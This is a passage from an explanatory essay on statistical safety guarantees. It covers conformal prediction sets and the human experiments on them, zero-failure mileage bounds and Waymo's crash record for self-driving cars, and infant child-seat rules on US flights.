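The proof assumes that the 19 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new case's score for its right answer is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20. The set includes every answer that scores no higher than the worst old score, so it can miss the right answer only when that answer's score is the worst of all 20, which happens one time in 20. Exchangeability is the only assumption about the data, but it can easily fail in practice, for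 example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

If no two scores are equal, the average coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), according to Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. For a 95 percent target, this gives:

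| Held-out cases | Threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | None, so every answer is in the set | 100% |
| 19 | Worst score | 95% |
| 38 | Worst score | 97.4% |
| 39 | Second-worst score | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50th-worst score | 95.0% |

This distribution-free guarantee is loose with 18 or 38 cases but almost exact with 1,000, so such guarantees need not be loose when there is enough data.

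### What the average leaves out

The 95 percent is an average over all patients. Suppose that 90 percent of patients have a common form of a disease, and the sets contain the right answer for 98 percent of them. The other 10 percent have a rare form, and the sets contain the right answer for only 68 percent of them. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer for 32 percent of patients with the rare form.

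Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes present the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Bellotti and Zhao make a similar mistake when they write that their patient has B or D with 95 percent probability. The method guarantees only that, in the long run, 95 percent of such sets will contain the correct answer.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible groups of held-out cases, whereas a hospital will probably calibrate its model once and then use it for months. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much this matters, using a model that sorted images of colon tissue into nine types. The coverage target was 90 percent. With 10 held-out images, 19 percent of the calibrations covered less than 85 percent of new images, but this problem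 disappeared with 200 held-out images.

The same thing can happen in the example with 19 cases, where a single calibration has about a 14 percent chance (0.9 to the 19th power) of covering less than 90 percent of patients. A hospital that uses the worst score as its threshold needs 59 cases to be 95 percent sure that a particular calibration covers at least 95 percent of patients. The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure bound for self-driving cars.

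### What makes a set large

A higher confidence level makes the sets larger and requires more data. The sets can exclude answers only with at least 19 held-out cases at 95 percent confidence, 99 at 99 percent and 999 at 99.9 percent. At 100 percent, the set always contains every answer.

A separate guarantee for each subgroup uses up data in the same way. If a hospital has 1,000 held-out cases and wants 95 percent coverage in each of 60 subgroups, it has only 16 or 17 cases per group, and all its prediction sets will contain every possible answer. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe this problem in aircraft design, where engineers want to know a model's error for each region of the aircraft but have few costly measurements from some regions. A guarantee for each individual is impossible without further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman showed in 2014 that, for predictions of a number,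 such a guarantee would make the average interval infinitely long almost everywhere (cited in Cotton, *Marginally Useful*, 2026).

But a set can also be large because the model is weak. If a model can't tell four equally common diseases apart, a set with 95 percent coverage has to contain all four nearly every time, and more held-out cases wouldn't shrink it. A developer can distinguish the two causes by checking the sets on fresh cases. If sets with a 95 percent target contain the right answer 99.5 percent of the time, the guarantee is loose. If they contain it 95 percent of the time and are still large, the cause is probably the model or the way it scores answers.

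The scoring can greatly affect the size of the sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated a model on 25,000 images with 1,000 possible labels. The sets contained the right label 96 percent of the time, against a target of 95 percent, so the guarantee was not loose. More than half of the images got a set of one label or none, but about 5 percent got more than 60 labels. A fixed list of the model's ten likeliest labels would have contained the right one 97.9 percent of the time. The long sets were therefore not needed for 95 percent coverage on average, but they kept coverage roughly even between images that were easy for the model and images that were hard for it.

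Long sets can still be useful. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, a 2026 study of cancer models, the set contained the right answer in 79.7 percent of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. Such a figure means little without the size of the sets, because a set of every possible answer would always contain the right one. For one breast cancer patient, the set had three entries, which showed that the tumor's HER2 status was uncertain and that the doctor should order another test before choosing a treatment.

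### Filtering the claims of a language model

The same ranking can be used to remove false claims from a language model's answer, even though such an answer has no short list of alternatives. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this idea with a method that splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score too low.

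To find the cutoff, people check the claims in *n* earlier answers and record, for each answer, the confidence of its most confident false claim. The cutoff is the value ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as before, and the method deletes every claim whose confidence does not exceed it. The remaining claims in a new answer then include no false ones with probability at least 1 − α, again on average and only if new answers resemble the earlier ones.

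Suppose people have checked 19 answers, and the two highest values are 0.97 and 0.88. A new answer contains ten claims. A 90 percent guarantee sets the cutoff at the 18th-lowest value, 0.88, which leaves the six claims that score above it. A 95 percent guarantee sets it at the 19th, 0.97, which leaves three. With only 18 checked answers, a 95 percent guarantee would require deleting every claim. The empty answer would satisfy the guarantee because it contains no false claims, but it would give the user nothing. The deleted claims may all have been true, because one confident error in an earlier answer can raise the cutoff for every later one.

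In tests on factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto reported correctness guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text. The models they used are now several generations old, and the method should remove fewer claims from the output of better ones. But an 80 percent guarantee allows one answer in five to contain an error, which is too many for medical advice, and a stricter guarantee removes more text.

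In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) addressed two problems with filtering: it can delete many accurate claims, because confidence scores are imperfect, and its reliability may vary with the topic. They trained the scoring function so that filtering keeps more claims, and let the method issue a weaker guarantee when a strong one would remove too much of the answer. A user might then get six claims with an 85 percent guarantee instead of two with a 95 percent guarantee.

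In Zheng and colleagues' chatbot experiment, partial answers put people off much less than bare refusals did. A filtered answer resembles a partial one, so filtering would probably drive away fewer users than refusing, as long as enough of the answer is left.

### Experiments with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third got no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which had about the same coverage as the lists of three but averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

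On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three, and clearly more accurate than people without help. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with lists of three. The sets didn't consistently make people faster. The model alone got 67.2 percent of the emotions right, and on names it was also more accurate than the people it helped. People with help did better than the model alone only on the photographs.

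In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, using the same model and target. Accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues used a harder task, in which 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Most of the images were distorted by blur, snow or frost. One group had no help. The others saw the model's most likely label, its ten most likely labels or a conformal set. Only the first two of these displays included the model's probabilities.

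| Images | No help | Likeliest label | Ten likeliest | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard and distorted, sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

A set of 30 labels almost doubled people's accuracy, while a set of 91 made no difference. Showing only the most likely label did more harm than good on these images, because that label was almost always wrong. On easy distorted images, accuracy was higher with the most likely label (89.6 percent) than with conformal sets (79.5 percent). Calibration on undistorted images doesn't guarantee anything for distorted ones, but the sets for the selected images still contained the right label at least 90 percent of the time, mostly because they were so long.

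On hard undistorted images, people with conformal sets were right 74.2 percent of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8 percent when they averaged 51.5. The difficulty of the images may explain some of this gap, because the model gives longer sets to harder images. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, even people without help did worse on the examples with large sets.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) separated the two effects by showing different people different sets for the same image. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Except on easy images, people were less likely to pick the right answer from a larger set, even when the set contained it, which is the best evidence that the size of a set itself makes people less accurate.

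They also compared a strict system, in which people had to choose from the set, with a lenient one that also offered "Other". People did better under the strict system at every confidence level worth using. When people could choose an answer outside the set, they rejected a correct answer inside it more often than they found one outside it.

A strict system can also lead people to wrong answers in cases they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure this harm as the share of cases in which a person is right without help and the set lacks the right answer. The measure assumes that removing wrong answers from a set never makes the right one harder to find. With a 95 percent guarantee, the harm occurs in at most 5 percent of cases on average. They found a trade-off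 between this harm and accuracy, so the most accurate system does not always cause the least harm.

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing paid online tasks, and doctors may behave differently. Straitouri and colleagues cite one study in which physicians and nurses used a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Their diagnoses improved in one of every eight to ten cases.

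### Choosing from the set

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has worked out how a person should use a prediction set. If a model's probabilities are reliable and it gives melanoma a probability of 3 percent, a doctor can use that to decide whether to refer the patient. A set that lists psoriasis and melanoma doesn't show which is more likely. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment formed their own view and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their choices. Hullman and colleagues show that different ways of using a set lead to different decisions, and that no single way is best for everyone who wants the best result on average.

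Someone who wants to limit the worst case can follow a clear rule: choose the action whose worst outcome, over all the answers in the set, is least bad. A doctor who follows it refers every patient whose set contains melanoma. If a stricter guarantee puts melanoma in 30 percent of sets instead of 10, referrals triple, even though no more patients have melanoma. Nichols and Zeckhauser would recommend deciding by expected value instead, but the doctor can't do that from a set without probabilities.

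Hullman and colleagues' other main objection is that the guarantee doesn't account for information the doctor has and the model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks in person. A doctor with strong evidence for a disease outside the set may therefore be right to ignore the set. This is a good argument against forcing experts to choose from a set. The success of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's strict system doesn't refute it, because their participants saw only the image.

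### Do people give up on large sets?

There is very little evidence on abandonment. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people chose an answer from the conformal set 92 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the task, almost exactly the coverage they had been told to expect, but those sets were short. *Should I stay or should I show?*, a 2026 study of AI advice, reports that people's stated trust in an AI system broadly matched how often they followed it. Nearly two thirds of the prediction sets in the trials analyzed contained a single answer.

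Zhang and colleagues tested much longer sets. Only about 1 percent of people with conformal sets said they relied entirely on their own judgment because the predictions were inaccurate or useless, and 10 percent said they looked at the set only when stuck. The share who took every answer from the set was 90 percent on undistorted images and 48 percent on distorted ones. Some of those who chose an answer outside the set may have been tired of long lists, and others may have recognized an object that the list lacked.

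Accuracy with sets of 91 labels was about the same as with no help. This could mean that people ignored the sets, or that they read them and learned nothing. Either way, ignoring these sets would have reduced accuracy very little, while ignoring the sets of 30 labels would have reduced it by about 20 percentage points. People who see too many useless sets may also stop reading the useful ones.

None of these experiments could detect whether people would stop using a tool that kept giving them long prediction sets, as a radiologist could after a month. The participants were doing a short paid task, about 20 minutes in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the set stayed on the screen throughout.

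The break-even formula gives the share of people who would have to give up on the tool in such an experiment to cancel the benefit of a stricter guarantee. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's study, people without help were wrong on 24 percent of images. Suppose that people who give up on the tool are also wrong 24 percent of the time, that people using it are wrong 10 percent of the time, and that a stricter guarantee lowers this to 8 percent. The break-even share is then 2/16, or 12.5 percent. If the longer sets instead raise the error rate among those who keep using the tool, the stricter guarantee does harm before anyone leaves. At the extreme, a set that contains every possible answer returns people to unaided judgment, even if they read it carefully.

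### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Improving the model is the most direct way to shorten the sets. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose first choice was right 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for the stronger one. The stronger model produced many more sets with a single answer, which help people most. Its lists of three also contained the right answer more often, but they improved people's accuracy much less because they always had three entries. Developers can also train a model to produce small sets from the start. Bellotti and Zhao report that this has worked for predicting both categories and numbers.

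A better score can help without any change to the model. Cotton explains why for numerical predictions, such as a patient's blood pressure. The usual method pools all the model's past errors and puts an interval of the same width around every prediction. Suppose half the patients are easy to predict, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly between −10 and 10. An interval of ±8 covers all the easy patients and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 90 percent overall. For the easy patients, it extends eight times as far as their largest error.

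Cotton proves that this loses a fixed amount of information, however much data the developer collects. The loss equals the mutual information between the error and the patient's data, which is how much the data still reveal about the likely error after the model has made its prediction. In the example, it is about 0.76 bits per prediction. The result concerns forecast quality, not how people use forecasts, and Cotton accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal for making a shortlist.

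Dividing each error by its expected size before ranking it avoids the loss. In the example, the interval becomes ±0.9 for easy patients and ±9 for hard ones. Both groups now have 90 percent coverage, and the average half-width falls from 8 to 4.95. The guarantee on average coverage is unchanged and holds even if the estimates of error size are poor, although the intervals would then be less useful.

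Adding held-out cases helps when there are few, but beyond a few hundred, more cases make little difference to a single guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra cases could be used to train a better model instead. Where subgroups need their own guarantees, a hospital can combine medically similar ones so that each combined group has enough cases.

Developers can also choose the confidence level that makes people most accurate. This changes the guarantee, but it avoids a level stricter than people need. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated their system on 120 images, which allowed 120 possible thresholds, and their search needed few trials for each. They assumed that a person who fails to pick the right answer from a set that contains it would also fail with any larger set, so they could use one response to evaluate many thresholds. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration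 with User-Specified Requirements*, a 2026 paper on prediction sets, cites another method, which builds sets step by step and made people more accurate than standard conformal sets did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for hard cases, where the set would be very long. A tool could show a doctor only the short sets and send the other patients to a specialist. The original guarantee applies to short and long sets together, so the developer would have to check coverage for the short ones separately. In Zhang and colleagues' data, coverage for undistorted images was reassuring, at 96.1 percent for sets of at most one label and 94.6 percent for sets of 2 to 15.

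## Self-driving cars and the demand for statistical proof

The rarer a failure is, the more data it takes to prove that a product avoids it. For the hospital's prediction sets, 59 held-out cases were enough. American drivers travel more than 90 million miles per death, so proving that a self-driving car kills fewer people takes hundreds of millions of miles. No developer can easily drive that far before carrying the public. If regulators demanded the proof first, people would stay in human-driven cars in the meantime.

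### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of causing a death on each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5 percent or less, a car that dangerous would rarely produce such a clean record, so the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*. The developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

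When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the distance is about 3/p.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, or about two months.

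The upper bound on a new fleet's death rate is loose however safe the cars are. After 27.5 million miles without a death, the highest rate consistent with the record is 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. This bound would be the same for a fleet of perfect cars as for a mediocre fleet that had been lucky.

Stricter safety requirements multiply the number of miles self-driving cars must be tested for. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) works through a case in which the cars must have half the human death rate, with an additional safety factor of two. This would take 844 million miles, four times as many as a test without those two requirements, assuming the same human death rate.

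Good cars often fail the test too. The chance of passing it depends on how many deaths a fleet would have in 275 million miles on average:

| Fleet's death rate | Expected deaths | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% lower | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet that halved road deaths would fail more than three times out of four.

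### After the first death

A fleet can still pass the test after a death, but it must drive more miles. By Kalra and Paddock's general formula, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles with one death, 711 million with three, and nearly 1.6 billion with ten.

Showing that the cars are better than people by a modest amount takes much longer. Over *n* miles, a fleet with death rate λ has about nλ deaths, and chance typically moves the count up or down by about √(nλ). If *H* is the human rate, the fleet should have n(H − λ) fewer deaths than human drivers. For 95 percent confidence, this gap must be at least 1.645 times the chance variation, which gives

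n = λ × (1.645/(H − λ))².

A fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to prove it is safer. Over that distance, human drivers would have 54 deaths and the fleet would be expected to have 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. The fleet would still have only a 50 percent chance of passing, because its actual number of deaths may be higher than expected. An 80 percent chance takes 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. The required distance depends on the inverse square of the difference in death rates, so a fleet with a 5 percent improvement would need 215 billion miles for the same chance.

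Large improvements are far easier to prove. A fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of being proven better after about 580 million miles. This calculation uses exact probabilities instead of the formula's normal curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 in 2022. At that rate, the zero-death test takes only 224 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to beat.

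### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Miles accumulate much faster once the public can ride. RAND's hypothetical test fleet would cover 22 million miles a year, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, covered about 50 million in three months. Its total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271 million in June.

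A rule that required proof before release would therefore cut off the main source of that proof. The people who would have ridden in the new cars would ride in human-driven ones instead, much like travellers who drive because a safety rule has made flying more expensive. Human driving is the alternative here, so its harm per use is *c* in the break-even formula.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated the harm caused by waiting for safer self-driving cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved.

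Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and in every scenario over 30. The number of additional lives saved could reach thousands over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

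Most of that benefit probably comes later, when the cars are much better. As a made-up example, suppose 35,000 people die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars cover a tenth of all miles and are 10 percent safer, they save 350 lives a year, or 1,750 over five years. If they later cover half of all miles and are 90 percent safer, they save 15,750 a year. Releasing the cars early would therefore save many lives if experience on the road brought that second stage forward by even a year.

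But early crashes could also delay the second stage. In the same example, if early release does not speed up the second stage, an 11 percent chance that a public backlash delays it by a year would offset the 1,750 lives saved at the start. RAND's result is persuasive if early release speeds up the cars' improvement without turning people against them, and much weaker otherwise.

There is some evidence of a backlash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that residents protested after Waymo cars killed animals, and that a San Francisco supervisor urged state lawmakers to let communities vote on whether to allow the cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), the head of the state highway safety offices' association complained that people expect these cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths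 that human drivers cause. Waymo still added about a fifth to its total mileage in spring 2026, but a crash that killed several people could have a far greater effect than the protests.

The two RAND studies are also hard to apply together. A regulator who adopted the 10 percent policy and demanded statistical proof based on deaths would need about 51 billion miles of driving for an 80 percent chance of obtaining it, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The policy is practical only if regulators accept other evidence, such as injury data, simulations or tests of particular situations.

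### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the most detailed evidence of this kind. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Per million miles, it compares with human drivers as follows:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
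| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that a federal order requires, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from surface streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate, because a national study estimated that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag comparison shows the same 82 percent reduction without such an adjustment.

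The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, checked the claim independently. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure for injury crashes.

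The results varied by city. Reportable crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The whole study included 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, so the city figures are much less certain than the combined figure.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison for a particular passenger. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Someone who takes a Waymo instead of driving home drunk avoids far more than the average risk, but someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver avoids less. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxis or human ride-hailing. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall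 and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, which adds miles. But with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo understates this margin when it argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before crashes went up.

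### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman had criticized the company for suggesting that it was already saving lives when "nobody knows how that will turn out yet". He estimated that Waymo, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. At its spring 2026 pace, it would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

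Waymo's present mileage is almost exactly what the zero-death test requires, but the data don't show whether it passed. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, and its summary does not separate the two outcomes. The upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all were. The national death rate from human driving has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, although that rate covers all roads and counts people killed, not crashes.

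Waymo cannot rule out from deaths alone that its cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers, but the evidence is overwhelmingly in its favor when serious injuries are counted as well. A regulator who looked only at deaths would rely on a loose bound and ignore a better estimate.

Using serious injuries as a guide to deaths assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. That is plausible, since Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and simulations of human crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

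A raw count of deaths can also mislead. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and caused him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo would fail a test that allows no deaths in any crash involving its cars because of this death, whether or not its car could have prevented it.

### New mistakes and new software

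An average can improve while a particular danger gets worse. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent lower than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent lower. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Every crash type Waymo lists is less common than with human drivers, but the remaining risk has a different pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for this reason, and its method works even for companies that don't publish their mileage.

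The zero-failure bound assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk. Human driving roughly fits the independence assumption, because one driver's mistake rarely leads a stranger to repeat it. But thousands of robotaxis share the same software, so an unfamiliar road layout can cause many of them to make the same mistake on the same day. Millions of uneventful miles on other streets are little evidence of how the cars will handle that layout.

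Each software update also slightly changes how the car drives. Waymo pools the data from all its releases, explaining that splitting it would make the results less certain. If a regulator restarted the 275-million-mile count after every update, a company that kept updating its software would never finish. But the regulator would also be unwise to assume that the latest release is as safe as the average of the earlier ones.

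Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has so far lasted through software changes, which is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier study that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. More than 97 percent of its driverless miles to date came later, with newer software, and the reduction is about the same. Injuries are also common enough to monitor for each release. If Waymo updated its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes at the present rate. An update that doubled the injury crash rate would probably be noticeable within a month or two, while one that doubled the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

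### California's freeway bar

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers passenger service and driverless testing.

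Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on May 18, and the DMV had responded with restrictions and corrective measures. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). These measures did not prevent the November incidents.

Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although California's order applied only in that state. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the pause on November 18 as the second halt to freeway rides in California that year. California's ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected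 the problem.

Waymo's 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so it does not count against the DMV's decision. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The DMV acted because several cars had together made a specific mistake that an earlier fix had failed to prevent, not because Waymo lacked proof. People on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car that enters at speed, so regulators did not need to wait for a death before acting.

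The bar probably pushes few people into much greater danger. Passengers can still take a Waymo on surface streets, hire a human driver or drive themselves, and highways built to a high standard are among the safest roads for human drivers. Nobody has published how many passengers chose each option, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Banning all of Waymo's driverless rides in California to stop a problem on freeways would have given up a large, measured safety benefit. By the company's figures, its cars have had about 600 fewer injury crashes over 149.5 million miles in the state than human drivers would have had, or about four fewer per million miles. If California's share of Waymo's mileage stays the same, a ban would remove about 27 million driverless miles every three months. Replacing them all with average human driving would add about 110 injury crashes. The increase would be smaller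 if some passengers walked, took a train or stayed at home.

California's approach is close to what Kalra and Paddock recommended in 2016. They wanted regulators to start with pilot projects, review the results on a schedule and change the requirements as evidence came in. This works only if regulators have the evidence. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo supplied driverless mileage for the insurance institute's study. The institute's researchers found ten reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate whether that was better or worse than human driving.

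## Child seats and baggage screening in air travel

In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. For decades, accident investigators and flight attendants have asked for a rule requiring every infant to have a seat and a restraint. The rule would protect infants who fly, but families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying for most of these trips, so the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

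### The case for a separate seat

In 1989, United Flight 232 crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa. Following procedure at the time, flight attendants told parents to wrap their babies in blankets and put them on the floor. Three of the infants were injured and one died, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Flight attendants want to ban lap babies on planes* (2023). In 1995, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require restraints for everyone on board.

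The FAA accepts that a lap is less safe than a child seat, but objects that a rule requiring child seats would save very few lives. For its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the agency reviewed airline accidents from late 1979 to August 2011 and found three infant deaths that a restraint would have prevented, in 1987, 1989 and 1994. The NTSB agreed with that count.

### Counting deaths in the air and on the road

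In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families could switch to driving before a rule requiring child restraints on planes caused more deaths than it prevented. From 1982 to 2001, US airlines had 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings. About 30 percent of these, or 8.3 per 100 million boardings, happened in crashes that somebody survived, where a restraint could make a difference.

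Newman and colleagues assumed that a restrained infant has half the average passenger's risk in such a crash, and that an unrestrained infant has 2.5 times the risk of a restrained one. These assumptions give 4.2 deaths per 100 million boardings with a restraint and 10.4 without, a difference of 6.2. American infants board about 6.5 million times a year, so the rule would save 0.4 lives a year. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6 lives a year.

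The estimate of road deaths starts from the national average of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles and uses 300 extra miles of driving for each flight a family gives up. It includes a factor of 1.5 because a family of three puts more people at risk than the average car does, and a factor of 0.3 because the driver would probably be about 30 years old, sober and on better roads than average. The result is 198 road deaths for every 100 million boardings that families replace by driving.

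These inputs fit the break-even formula if each use is one boarding by a family of three. At the average passenger's risk, such a family has about 83 deaths per 100 million boardings. That is *b*, the harm with the infant restrained. Holding the infant on a lap adds 6.2, so *a* is about 89, and *c* is 198. The break-even share is then

6.2/(198 − 83) = 5.4%,

which is the threshold that Newman and colleagues report. It depends heavily on the assumptions about driving:

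| Assumption | Road deaths per 100 million boardings replaced | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 198 | 5.4% |
| 200 miles of driving per boarding | 132 | 13% |
| 400 miles of driving per boarding | 265 | 3.4% |
| Families have a fifth of the average road risk | 135 | 12% |
| Families have the average road risk | 675 | 1% |

Below about 135 miles, driving is safer than flying with a baby on one's lap, so switching cannot raise total deaths.

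Newman and colleagues did not estimate how many families would switch. In 1995 the FAA had put the share at about 20 percent, far above the threshold. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which favored a rule, replied that "no data support this argument". Even if nobody switched, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each death it prevented, assuming each infant's round trip cost $200.

### The FAA's decision

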